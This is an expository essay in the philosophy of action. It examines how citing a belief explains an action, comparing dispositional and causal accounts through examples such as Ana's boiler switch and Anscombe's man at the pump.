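# How beliefs explain actions: dispositional accounts, causal accounts and their rivals

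## What it is to explain an action by a belief

A belief explanation explains what a person did by citing something the person believes. If someone asks why Sydney walked to the fridge, a natural answer is that Sydney thought there was beer in it and wanted one. This example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which treats belief and desire as the basic elements of folk psychology, the ordinary understanding of why people act as they do. Historians and courts explain actions in the same way as people do in everyday talk. Most philosophers accept that these explanations are often true but disagree about what the belief contributes to them.

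Suppose Ana comes home to a cold house and flips a switch in the hall to heat it. She does this because she believes the switch controls the boiler. In fact, it controls only a lamp, which comes on, and the house stays cold.

Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not involve doubt, faith or even attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that a person can have only a few of their beliefs in mind at once, and Ana may have believed for years, even while asleep, that the switch controls the boiler. The content of her belief is what she believes, namely that the switch controls the boiler. Other attitudes can have the same content. Her brother might doubt that the switch controls the boiler, and her landlord might hope that it does. Desire is the attitude of wanting something to be so, and philosophers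 tend to use the word broadly. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, uses "want" so broadly that a man who makes a polite remark because he thinks he should be polite counts as wanting to be polite.

Ana's purpose is what she flips the switch to bring about, a warm house. Flipping the switch is a constituent act, a smaller act by which she does, or in this case tries to do, something larger. She also has a means-end belief, a belief that doing one thing is a way of doing or achieving another. Hers is that flipping this switch is a way to heat the house. This is a different belief from the one about what the switch controls, and she gets to it from that one only because she also believes that the boiler heats the house. Everyday explanations usually mention one of these items and leave the hearer to fill in the rest. In one of Alston's examples,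 a man leaves a meeting "because it was 8:00", and the hearer supplies his wish to be somewhere else and his belief that he had to leave by then to get there.

A disposition is a readiness to behave or react in certain ways in certain conditions. A glass has a disposition to shatter when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the striking the stimulus condition and the shattering the manifestation of the disposition. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. People have dispositions too, so it can be true that Corina runs a six-minute mile even while she is in bed.

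### Three questions about belief

One question about belief is what sort of thing it is. It might be a representation, something in the mind that stands for how things are, or a fact about how a person is ready to act. Another is what makes it true that a particular person has a particular belief. A third is what citing the belief adds to an explanation of what the person did.

How a belief explains an action is a separate question from what it takes to have a belief and from whether beliefs are real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like an ordinary human being, although nobody knows what goes on inside him. Whether he believes that tax returns are due on April 15 depends on what it takes to have a belief. Even if everyone agreed that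 behaving as he does is enough, it would still be unclear how his belief about the deadline explains his filing a return on April 14. Agreeing that beliefs are real does not settle this either. Capraru notes in *Why are people often rational?* that the philosophers who deny that reasons cause actions still accept that people have beliefs and desires, and that reasons explain what people do.

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which shaped the modern debate, begins with the question of how a person's own reason for doing something is related to the action it explains. Hieronymi's *Reasons for Action* (2011) takes up the same question. Dispositional and causal accounts of belief explanation disagree about the same question applied to belief, which is how a belief is related to the action it explains.

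### Four requirements on an answer

Ana also believes that the click of the switch brings the dog downstairs, and she would quite like the dog's company, so this belief favours flipping the switch too. But this evening she flips it only for the heat. An account of belief explanation should be able to explain what makes that true. The selection requirement is that an account should distinguish the belief a person acted on from others the person held that would also have favoured the act.

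Philosophers have many cases in which someone has a belief and a desire that could explain an action but acts for a different reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut, though he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Capraru's traveller, Amelie, has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Capraru calls whatever picks out the reason she acted on the "reason selector", a name that leaves open what the selector is. Having the belief and the desire is therefore not enough for them to explain the action. Alvin Goldman, in a passage that Alston quotes, argues that saying someone flipped a switch in order to turn on the light implies more than that he had the relevant want and belief.

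An account of selection should allow that a person can act on more than one belief at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes someone who hoovers early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The same person might have had both reasons and acted on just one of them. An action's purpose also does not always determine which belief the person acted on. Suppose Ana believes that the switch controls the boiler and also believes that it controls an electric heater in the hall. Either belief would make flipping it a way to heat the house. She might act on her belief about the boiler without thinking of the heater at all, and someone who knew only that she flipped the switch to heat the house could not tell which belief she acted on.

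Identifying an agent's belief and purpose does not yet connect them to the act. Ana wants a warm house, and she flips a switch, but the desire and the movement have nothing to do with each other on their own. Connection is the requirement to show why the agent did this act for that purpose, and the means-end belief is the obvious candidate for the link. Flipping the switch also turned on the lamp, but Ana did not flip it in order to do so. Similarly, in Davidson's best-known example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. An account must therefore connect Ana's act with the heating, even though it never came on, while excluding the lamp that did.

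Alston observes that acts can serve purposes in several ways. Turning a key makes the engine start. Opening the refrigerator only puts a person in a position to get a beer. In the right company, saying "That's very nice" is itself being polite, and the politeness is not a later effect of the remark. Ana thinks of her switch as working like the key. An account that covered only cases like hers would leave out much of what people do in order to do something else.

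It is also somewhat unclear which belief makes the connection. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, distinguishes a general belief from a belief about one particular act. In Ana's case, the general belief is that she would heat the house by flipping the switch, and she could have held it all her life without touching the switch. The particular belief is that this flip is heating the house, and she cannot have it until the flip is under way. On Hunter's reading, Davidson held that the general belief causes the action and makes sense of it, while the particular belief is the agent's awareness of what she is doing.

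A further requirement, error, is that the account must work when the belief is false, as Ana's is. People often explain actions without mentioning beliefs. In an example from *From the agent's point of view* (Phillips 2021), someone is staring into a tree because there is a golden oriole in it. But suppose the birdsong they hear is coming from a loudspeaker in the branches. Then there is no bird to explain the staring, and we have to say that the person thinks there is an oriole in the tree. Likewise, we cannot explain what Ana did by saying that the switch controls the boiler, because it does not, or that the house got warm, because it did not.

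If someone asked Ana herself, she would probably say "It's the boiler switch" and not mention her state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action uses Othello to explain such answers. Desdemona's supposed infidelity moves Othello to kill her. The infidelity is a fiction, but he does believe in it, and that fact explains the killing. Nothing favours the killing, whether or not real infidelity ever could. In the same way, the reason Ana would offer is false, though the explanation that cites her belief is true.

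Even a true belief can explain an action that the fact believed does not seem to explain. Phillips describes Liz, who needs a Jersey cow and goes to Hereford because she believes that the market there has Jerseys. The market does have them, but a friend had told her about the market in Hertford, and she later mixed up the towns. It seems wrong to say that Liz goes to Hereford because the market there has Jerseys, since her belief is true only by luck. Phillips also notes that if someone looks into the tree because there is an oriole in it, it seems to follow that the person looks because of a belief that there is one. The belief can explain the looking even when there is no oriole, so the dependence runs one way. Philosophers still dispute whether explanations that cite facts the agent knows are nonetheless different in kind from those that cite beliefs.

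The remaining requirement, information, is that citing the belief should tell us more than that the agent was prone to do what she did. The standard cautionary example comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a medical student, asked why opium makes people sleep, replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to induce sleep. Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, traces several complaints about this answer. The oldest is that it is circular, because opium's having the power seems to be the very fact that it reliably puts people to sleep. Treating the power as something further avoids the circle but makes the power look mysterious. Taylor still gives the answer some credit, since it at least attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. The explanation also seems less hopeless for a single event, as when we say that Laura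 fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue.

"Ana flipped the switch because she was prone to flip it" suggests little more than that nobody pushed her hand. "Because she believed that it controls the boiler" is far more useful. A listener who knows that Ana wants a warm house can now expect her to be puzzled when a lamp comes on instead, and to try something else once an electrician has explained the wiring. The listener can also expect that on a hot day, with the same belief, she would leave the switch alone. An account of belief explanation should explain where this extra information comes from.

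### Dispositional and causal accounts

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to have a pattern of dispositions. If Ana believes that the switch controls the boiler, she is disposed to flip it when she is cold, to say yes if asked whether it controls the boiler, and to be surprised if it doesn't. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, includes dispositions to feel and think as well as to behave. The view seems natural because a belief, like fragility, can last for years without showing, and because people explain a breakage by saying that the glass was fragile.

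On a causal account, a belief explains an action by being one of its causes. In the version that Davidson made standard, a desire and a belief that the action would help satisfy it together cause the action, and also show why it appealed to the agent. This account seems natural partly because the "because" in "because she believed it" looks like the one in "the window broke because the ball struck it". Causation is also an obvious candidate for what separates the belief an agent acted on from those that played no part.

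A dispositional account starts with what makes it true that Ana has the belief, and a causal account starts with the belief's role in explaining her action. Because these are different questions, someone can hold both accounts, and many functionalists in effect do. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is, such as a belief or a pain, because of its typical causes and effects, much as a hard drive is a hard drive because of what it does in a computer, whether its case is plastic or steel. Functionalists commonly say that perception and inference typically cause beliefs, and that a belief that some act would lead to some result, together with a desire for that result and no stronger desire against it, typically causes an intention to do the act.

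According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief, a dispositional account can be seen as a limiting case of functionalism that defines belief only by its effects, not its usual causes. Ana's belief is then a state apt to cause her to flip the switch when she is cold, to say yes when someone asks about the boiler, and so on. This account is both dispositional and causal, but not every dispositionalist holds it. Gilbert Ryle, the best known of them, did not think that dispositions cause their manifestations, and on a view like his, Ana's belief could explain her flipping the switch without causing it.

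## How belief joins the purpose of an action to the acts that make it up

Dispositional and causal accounts both have to explain how a belief connects an act with its purpose. Ana's belief connects only two things, flipping a switch and heating a house. Most actions have more steps, and philosophers usually study the connection with an example that has four.

### The man at the pump

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live with their families. Someone else has put a slow poison in the water source, hoping that better people will come to power if the leaders die, and has told the man all this. As the man pumps, his muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm (passage reprinted in the University of Notre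 Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*). Anscombe asks which of the many true descriptions is the description of his action.

Suppose we ask the man why he is moving his arm up and down. He says he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says he is filling the tank, and if we ask why he is filling it, he says he is poisoning the household. Each answer describes more of what he is already doing and gives his purpose in doing what we asked about. Anscombe calls this series the A–D order. Every item after the first is an intention with which he does the one before it, and the last is an intention with which he does all the others.

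Each description also depends on more of the man's surroundings than the one before. Moving his arm counts as pumping only because his hand is on the pump handle. Whether pumping fills the tank depends on the pipes, and whether filling the tank poisons anyone depends on what is in the water.

We could also ask why he is poisoning the household. He might say that he wants good people in power, but we wouldn't say that he is already installing a government by working a pump handle. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that such questions can continue until the answers describe a future aim rather than anything happening now. An answer of that kind gives only the intention with which he acts.

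The man never mentions the shadow or the clicking. If we asked him why he was tapping out a rhythm, he might say that he hadn't noticed he was. For Anscombe, he would then be rejecting the question, which shows that he is not tapping out the rhythm intentionally. If he said "For no particular reason" instead, he would be accepting the question and answering it.

Believing that an act will have some result is not enough, however, to make that result its purpose. Anscombe also considers a man who knows about the poison but says that he doesn't care about it and is only doing his usual job. He rightly believes that his pumping will poison the household, but he does not pump in order to poison them. She also doubts that people can settle what they intend just by what they say about it. She had a practical interest in the matter, having opposed Oxford's award of an honorary degree in 1956 to Harry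 Truman, who ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, one defence of Truman that she rejected was that he had merely signed a piece of paper.

The man's reasoning runs in the opposite direction from our "Why?" questions, which lead from his moving arm to the poisoning. He starts from wanting to poison the household and works out how to do it. Filling the tank with this water would poison them, pumping would fill the tank, and moving his arm would work the pump, so he moves his arm. Anscombe, following Aristotle, calls this practical reasoning. She thinks it would be absurd to suppose that people usually go through all the steps in their heads. We write the steps out to show an order among the things a person does, the same order that the "Why?" questions bring out. Still, each step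 depends on a means-end belief, something the man takes to be true about how to get the next thing done.

### One action or four?

Anscombe argues that the man performs one action rather than four. In these circumstances, she reasons, moving his arm with his fingers round the handle is pumping, and it is also filling the tank and poisoning the household (quoted in Pfeifer 1989, *Actions and Other Events*). Davidson likewise counts only one action when the man in his light-switch example alerts the burglar. An action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Davidson holds that people never do more than move their bodies, and that what follows depends on nature.

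Pfeifer borrows the names "unifiers" for philosophers who hold this view and "multipliers" for those who count several actions. He sets out three objections to Davidson made by Alvin Goldman, a leading multiplier, and others. Suppose Donald pulls a trigger and kills Alvin. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that killing Alvin caused the gun to fire. Davidson holds that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects, so by his own test the pulling and the killing seem to be different events.

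Another objection concerns the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light, or turn on the light by turning on the light. If the flipping and the turning on were the same action, it is hard to see how "by" could hold between them in only one direction. The remaining objection is about time. Anscombe herself asks when the man poisons the household. If the poisoning is just the pumping, he has finished poisoning them when he lets go of the handle, perhaps weeks before anyone falls ill.

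A unifier can reply that "by" relates descriptions of an action, some of which depend on others. They can also reply to the objection about timing, since an event can come to fit a description after it is over. A photograph of someone can turn out to be the last one ever taken of them without any change to the photograph. In the same way, the pumping may become a poisoning when the household falls ill. The causal objection is harder to answer because it relies on Davidson's own test. But it also relies on our intuition that "killing Alvin caused the gun to fire" is false, and the sentence may instead be true but misleading.

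Goldman's alternative is a theory of how one act produces another. The linguist Sebastian Löbner (2018), in *Cascades*, explains that for Goldman every act belongs to exactly one type, so moving an arm and filling a tank are different acts even when a person does both in one go. The lower act "generates" the higher one. Goldman distinguishes four kinds of generation:

- In causal generation, an act causes an event, and the higher act consists in causing it. Flipping a switch makes a light come on, so it generates turning on the light.
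- In conventional generation, a rule makes one act count as another. A driver who extends an arm out of the car window signals a turn.
- In simple generation, the circumstances are enough. Someone who jumps 6 feet 3 inches outjumps George, if George has jumped less.
- In augmentation, the higher act is the lower one with some further fact added, as when someone moves his head and thereby moves it from side to side.

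All four are meant to fit one definition. The lower act and certain conditions together guarantee the higher act, though neither does so alone, and the agent would not have done the higher act if either had been missing. Critics found pairs of acts that fit this definition although neither act intuitively generates the other. Löbner accepts the counterexamples but doesn't think they refute the idea of generation itself. Goldman had said in his book that ordinary speakers already grasp this idea when they use "by", and that it should not depend on whether any particular definition succeeds.

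Some positions fall in between. Beardsley (1975), in *Actions and Events*, counts acts as distinct when the generation is causal but not when it is of the other three kinds. He would therefore count several actions at the pump but only one in the driver's signal. Löbner thinks both sides are partly right. He suggests that there is one doing in the world and that the several acts are ways people conceive of it.

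Whether the man performs one action or many matters less for explaining actions than it seems to. Filling the tank and casting a shadow may be the same action under two descriptions, or two acts generated by moving his arm. Either view needs something else to explain why he moves his arm in order to fill the tank and not in order to cast a shadow. Goldman explains this by the agent's plan, which contains his wants and his beliefs about what his acts would generate.

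### Acts as parts of a larger action

Michael Thompson, in his book *Life and Action*, starts from explanations that mention no mental states, such as a cook's remark, "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette." Thompson calls this a naive explanation because it explains one action by another (Speaks 2009, *Naive and sophisticated action theories*). A sophisticated explanation would cite what the cook wants or intends. Thompson argues that naive explanations are more fundamental, whereas most philosophers assume that a sophisticated explanation underlies every naive one.

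Breaking the eggs is only one phase of making the omelette. Describing the egg-breaking more widely would not make it the whole job, because the cook still has to beat and fry the eggs. Thompson's account is therefore a useful supplement to Anscombe's. All the man's pumping may be the same action as his filling the tank, but a single stroke of the handle is only part of that action, and he makes the stroke because he is filling the tank.

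Thompson concludes that people explain an act by placing it in a larger action that is still under way. Speaks (2009), in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations*, illustrates this with grammar. "I walked to the corner because I was walking to school" gives a reason, but "I walked to the corner because I walked to school" does not. Zheng, in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action*, objects that Thompson considers only how a part relates to the whole, when one part of a complex action can also explain another. A man might oil a pump's handle because he is going to pump, and both acts are parts of filling the tank.

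Thompson supports his view by imagining people who can explain what they do only by saying what else they are doing. They might later learn to say "I'm going to bake a cake", and later still to distinguish the cases in which the cake may never get baked. He suggests that they would then have words for wanting and intending. This is a plausible account of how such words could arise, but Speaks asks what it shows about which explanations are more fundamental. The answer is not obvious, because an explanation could come first in the history of a language and still depend on facts that its speakers had no words for yet.

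### Two beliefs about the pumping

Hunter finds two kinds of belief in Davidson, and the man at the pump has both. He has the general belief that he would fill the tank by pumping and the singular belief that this very pumping is filling it. He needs a general belief for each link in the series, including one about how to work the pump and one about what the water would do to the household.

Hunter explains that Davidson needs the belief that helps to cause the action to be general, because a cause has to exist before its effect, and before the man starts there is no pumping for him to have a singular belief about. He can only have beliefs about what pumping would do. Davidson was not clear about this in 1963, when he wrote that someone who acts for a reason believes that "his action is of that kind", which is a belief about the action itself. He even allowed that the person might be remembering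 this, though nobody can remember an action before doing it. In a later paper, "Intending", he wrote instead that someone who does one thing with the intention of doing another believes that in doing the first he will, or probably will, be doing the second.

Both beliefs seem to matter. Suppose the man leans on the pump while daydreaming and rocks the handle without realising it. He wants the tank full, believes that pumping would fill it, and is in fact pumping. But he isn't pumping in order to fill the tank, because he has no idea that he is pumping and so lacks the singular belief. Hunter adds that this belief must be about oneself as the agent. If I know that Roger is controlling my arm with a computer, I may believe that my arm's rising is his raising it, but that belief is not awareness of an action of mine.

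The two beliefs together are still not enough. The man who is only doing his job believes that pumping this water would poison the household and that his present pumping is doing so. He and the poisoner have the same beliefs but use them differently.

### Alston's action plans

Alston proposes to explain that use by action plans, which are representations of a goal and the means to it that the agent uses to guide an action while it is going on. He compares the plan to a template against which the agent checks what is happening. Someone getting a beer from the refrigerator, for example, keeps track of whether their hand has reached the handle, whether their grip is firm and whether the door is opening. If the handle sticks, they notice at once and try something else.

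A person can have a means-end belief without its content being part of their plan. Alston believes that opening the refrigerator displaces air molecules, but he does not check whether they have moved and would do nothing if they hadn't. Similarly, the man at the pump would carry on if the clicking stopped, but would look for the cause if the water stopped. The same test distinguishes the poisoner from the man who is only doing his job. If both learned that the poison had washed out of the source, the poisoner would have to reconsider his plan, while the other man would keep pumping.

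Within a plan, the means depend on the goal. The agent includes grasping and pulling only because they believe these acts will probably get the door open, and drops them if the door swings open by itself. Alston bases his account of "in order to" on this dependence. On his account, "she opened the refrigerator in order to get a beer" means that opening it was in the plan guiding her action because she believed that doing so would enable her to get one.

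Alston thinks his account explains more than one that looks only at what led up to the action. Suppose someone goes to the refrigerator for tonic water and, as he starts to open the door, decides he would rather have a beer. From then on he is opening it in order to get a beer, although he started because he wanted tonic water. Alston's account also fits how people know their own purposes. A person who knows what she is doing usually knows what she is doing it for, and on Alston's view she knows both by being aware of the plan she is following.

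The proposal says that the act is in the plan *because* the agent believes it will serve the goal, but it doesn't explain this "because", which is very close to the one that needed explaining. Alston grants that an agent's use of a plan makes a causal contribution to the action, but he denies that people who give a purpose are citing causes. Similarly, a computer user can say that a program is making a space in order to insert a paragraph without saying anything about the hardware. This leaves open whether the belief's own contribution is causal.

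### The pump with a cut pipe

Suppose that someone has cut the pipe between the pump and the tank, and the man does not know. He works the handle as before, and the water runs into the ground. He is still pumping in order to fill the tank, but he isn't filling it or poisoning anyone.

When the pipe is not sound, Anscombe's series stops early, because "filling the tank" is no longer a true description of anything he does. Goldman's chain stops in the same place, because pumping generates filling only if the pipe is sound. The naive explanation "He is pumping because he is filling the tank" is false.

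Speaks discusses an objection to Thompson. Someone says "I'm getting a knife because I'm making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich" before finding out there is no jelly. The explanation may be false, but the person still gets the knife for a reason. It seems the reason should be the same whether or not there is jelly, so it must be something like a desire, which the person has in both cases.

Thompson first replies that the argument would also show that people never have reasons to do anything, only reasons to try, since the person might also fail to get the knife if all the knives were dirty. Thompson finds that absurd, but Speaks points out that the absurdity would show only that the argument goes wrong somewhere. Thompson's second reply is that wanting and intending are much closer to acting than to believing. People want *to* walk to school but believe *that* they will. On a natural reading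 of Thompson, wanting to cross the street, intending to cross it and being in the middle of crossing it are all stages of one event.

Thompson can therefore say that, even though the pipe is cut, the man is pumping because he is trying to fill the tank, or because he intends to. Both explanations are true, and neither mentions a belief. But we can still ask why pumping counts as trying to fill the tank when no pipe leads there. If the man knew about the cut and kept pumping for the exercise, his arm would move in the same way, but he would not be trying to fill the tank. Only his belief that pumping will fill the tank connects his pumping with it. Thompson might answer that the belief is part of intending to fill the tank by pumping, not something separate. That may be right, but then the explanation by intention works only because the intention includes the belief.

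A test from Anscombe gives the same result. She holds that someone can do one thing so that another will happen only if he would treat the objection "But it won't happen if you do that" as incompatible with his having that intention. The man at the pump cannot accept that pumping won't fill the tank and still say he is pumping to fill it. If the pipe is cut, the objection is correct, but he can still be pumping to fill the tank because he believes the pipe is intact and would reject the objection.

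Alston's account easily explains this case. The man's plan still has a full tank as its goal, and it still includes pumping because he believes that pumping will fill the tank. The plan can guide him whether or not it will succeed. The plan also explains what he would do next if he saw the water running into the ground.

### Does every purposive action need a means-end belief?

The example of the cut pipe supports the claim that whenever someone does one thing in order to do another, a means-end belief connects the two actions. Several kinds of action seem not to fit this claim.

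McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, argues that philosophers have generalised from cases like taking an umbrella, where someone chooses a tool for a purpose. A man who wants to flex his finger just flexes it, without any belief about the best way to do so. People swallow food, as animals do, without concluding that swallowing is a good way to get it into the stomach. McGinn adds that someone who wrongly believes he wants to be a doctor may apply to medical school without having that desire.

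The man who flexes his finger is not really a counterexample. If he flexes it just because he wants to, he has no further purpose, so there is nothing for a means-end belief to connect. If he wants to find out whether it is broken, he does think he might find out by flexing it. The applicant lacks a desire but presumably believes that applying is a way to get into medical school. Swallowing is a harder case. Most adults would be astonished to learn that swallowing did not carry food to the stomach, and on a dispositional account that may be enough for them to count as believing that it does. But people don't act on every belief they have, and McGinn could say that adults swallow as infants do, and that the belief plays no part.

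Habit and skill raise a similar problem. A good typist does not think about where the keys are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action mentions Butcher Ding, a character in the classic Daoist text *Zhuangzi*. On one reading, he stops thinking about his work and so reaches such harmony with it that he no longer needs to make an effort. Alston replies that a plan can guide people without their being conscious of it. Drivers pay no attention to their separate movements until something goes wrong, and then they notice immediately, which suggests that they were keeping track all along. Alston leaves it to psychologists to say how detailed such plans are. His reply shows that skilled people monitor what they do, but not that they use beliefs to do so, since a skill might include its own ways of correcting mistakes.

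Some actions serve no further purpose. Alston treats a walk that someone takes "just because he felt like it" as a limiting case, in which the plan includes walking for its own sake. We need no means-end belief to explain why the person walks, though we may need one to explain why he puts on his boots. Anscombe would agree that such actions are intentional, but she argues that they could not be the only kind. If people could never say anything except "for no particular reason", neither her question "Why?" nor intentional action would exist.

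In Davidson's best-known case of doubt, a man writes heavily on a page to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, and he doesn't believe with any confidence that it is. Davidson says that if the man is making ten legible copies, he is making them intentionally. Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (2004) presents the case as an objection to Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing it. It also reports Kieran Setiya's weaker principle that someone who acts intentionally does at least *something* in the belief that he is doing it. The copier fits this principle because he certainly believes that he is writing.

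Hunter thinks that this is all Davidson required and that Anscombe would not have objected. Davidson holds that a person must be aware of an intentional action under at least one of the descriptions under which it is intentional, but not under all of them. Anscombe thinks that people commonly fail to recognize their larger aims, but that mistakes about the more immediate descriptions of what they are doing are necessarily rare.

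That protects the copier's awareness of what he is doing, but it doesn't explain how he connects pressing hard with making ten copies. Davidson's phrase "or probably will be" is too strong here, because the copier may not think success is probable. He must believe something weaker, perhaps that pressing hard gives the tenth sheet a better chance than writing lightly would. If he thought that pressing made no difference, it would be hard to understand why he pressed. A means-end belief can therefore be a belief about chances. The copier also passes Anscombe's test, since doubting that the copies will come out is different from accepting that they won't.

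### The smallest acts

If every act needed a smaller act as its means, and a belief to connect the two, the man at the pump would need infinitely many beliefs before he could move his arm. Most philosophers avoid this by saying that some actions are basic. A person does a basic action without doing it by means of any other action, so on this view it needs no means-end belief. Goldman's examples include bending a knee and shrugging a shoulder. Roughly, an act of this kind is basic for someone who, in normal conditions, would do it just by wanting to, without relying on any knowledge of what generates or causes what.

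Thompson denies that there are any basic actions. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, traces Thompson's argument to the fact that every action takes time. Raising an arm has an earlier part and a later part, and the person does the earlier part because he is raising his arm. So the earlier part is an intentional action too, and it has parts of its own. Thompson accepts that anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many. According to Speaks, Thompson thinks this sounds impossible only to those who assume that a person must have each act in mind beforehand.

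This would stop the regress of beliefs without stopping the regress of acts. But if a man raises his arm halfway because he is raising it all the way, one act serves another and it seems that no belief connects them, so the means-end claim would fail for the smallest parts of every action. A defender of the claim could say that the man does believe, in some undemanding sense, that raising his arm halfway is part of raising it all the way, but it is doubtful that he has infinitely many such beliefs. Alston disagrees, saying that at some level a person must carry out an intention without representing any means to it or any part of it.

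Frost argues that, within limits, agents themselves determine how their actions divide, because the division depends on what they would count as succeeding or failing at. On this view, both sides are wrong to think the matter is settled in advance for everyone. Someone using a pump for the first time may think of lifting the handle and pushing it down as two things to get right. For someone who has pumped every day for years, a stroke of the handle may be a single thing, and so may ten minutes of pumping. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) makes the related point that people often know what they are doing only in broad terms, as when someone knows that he is raising his arm but not which muscles he is using to do it.

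If Frost is right, the regress does not threaten the means-end claim, because an action divides into means and ends only as finely as the agent's own view of it does, and the means-end beliefs need to go no further. The man believes that pumping will fill the tank, but he may have no beliefs about how to move his arm. Thompson would reply that the early part of the arm's movement still has an explanation, whatever the man thinks about it. It does, but we may be able to explain it as part of raising the arm without adding that he does it in order to raise the arm.

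## Whether a belief explains an action as a disposition does

When a stone breaks a glass, we can explain the breakage by saying that the stone hit it or that the glass was brittle. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that "because" has a different sense in each explanation. With "because a stone hit it", we cite the event that caused the breakage. With "because it was brittle", we cite a general fact about the glass rather than an event, roughly that if anything struck or twisted it sharply, it would fly into fragments and not stretch or dissolve. The stone's impact fits the "if" part and the shattering fits the "then" part, and for Ryle that completes the explanation. A dispositional account of belief explanation treats "because she believed that the switch controls the boiler" in the same way as "because it was brittle".

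### Thin ice

Ryle's example is a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other people. On Ryle's view, to believe that the ice is thin is to be prone to do and feel such things, which have little in common except that we need the phrase "thin ice" to describe each one. Ryle warns against looking for a hidden act of believing behind them, just as we don't suppose that a solicitor who drafts wills and defends clients also performs a separate, hidden act of "solicitoring".

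Ryle calls statements about dispositions "inference-tickets". If we know that John Doe knows French, we can infer from his having read a French telegram that he understood it. If we know what the skater believes, we can predict that he will keep to the edge and explain afterwards why he did. Ryle denies that these inferences need some further, hidden fact to support them. He argues that people already make them successfully, and that anyone who demanded such a fact would need another to justify inferring that the first exists.

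He also thinks that "because he knows that the ice is thin" is a different kind of explanation. Knowing is an ability to get things right, whereas believing is only a tendency.

### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops Ryle's view using what he calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some of these are behavioural, such as a disposition to go to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others are phenomenal, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the beer gone. Others are cognitive, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. A person has this belief if they match the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. No single disposition is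 necessary or sufficient, and how closely the person must match the stereotype depends partly on why we are asking.

The stereotype holds only if other things are equal. If Joe is stingy, he may not offer his beer to a thirsty guest, and if speaking would set off a bomb, he won't mention it to anyone. Schwitzgebel counts such failures as excused, so they are not evidence that Joe lacks the belief. He doubts that anyone could list all the excuses, but points out that scientists also rely on generalisations whose exceptions they cannot list.

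Schwitzgebel offers this as an account of when a person has a belief, but it is less clear how the account explains an action. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as being hot-tempered. If beliefs are like traits, citing Ana's belief explains why she flipped the switch by placing that act in a familiar pattern of acts, feelings and thoughts. He is less definite about whether the pattern causes anything. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note in *Against dispositionalism* (2017) that he admits he is unsure what to say about how dispositions cause things.

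### Stalnaker's formula

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defines belief with a single formula instead of a list of dispositions. On this formula, believing something means being disposed to do whatever would tend to get one what one wants if that belief and one's others were true. He defines desire similarly, so that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

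Ana wants a warm house and believes that the switch she flips controls the boiler. Her belief explains the flip by showing that it would have warmed the house if the belief had been true. Stalnaker therefore mentions how the act would serve what the person wants, which a list of typical behaviour can leave out.

### Does "because it was fragile" explain anything?

According to the triviality objection, dispositional accounts make explanations by belief trivial. If believing that the switch controls the boiler is partly a matter of being disposed to flip it when one is cold, then "she flipped the switch because she believed it controlled the boiler" may seem to mean only that she flipped it because she was disposed to.

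Explanations by disposition are not always trivial, however. Suppose a ball breaks a window and someone explains this by saying that the glass was fragile. The explanation sounds empty if we already assume that windows are fragile. But if we were wondering whether the ball was moving unusually fast, we learn that it need not have been, because an ordinary blow breaks fragile glass. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject dispositional accounts but accept that dispositions can be informative in this way. They say that knowing someone is conscientious helps us understand why he has no credit card debt and predict that he won't leave dirty dishes in the sink.

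Beliefs are more informative than most dispositions because people can manifest them in so many ways. Ryle observes that we can predict roughly one kind of action from "he is a cigarette-smoker" but many from "he is greedy". We learn little from "He lit a cigarette because he is a smoker", but "He kept to the edge because he believed that the ice was thin" connects what he did with the warnings he would give, the questions he could answer and the shudder he might feel. A dispositional account can therefore explain much of what we learn from hearing about Ana's belief.

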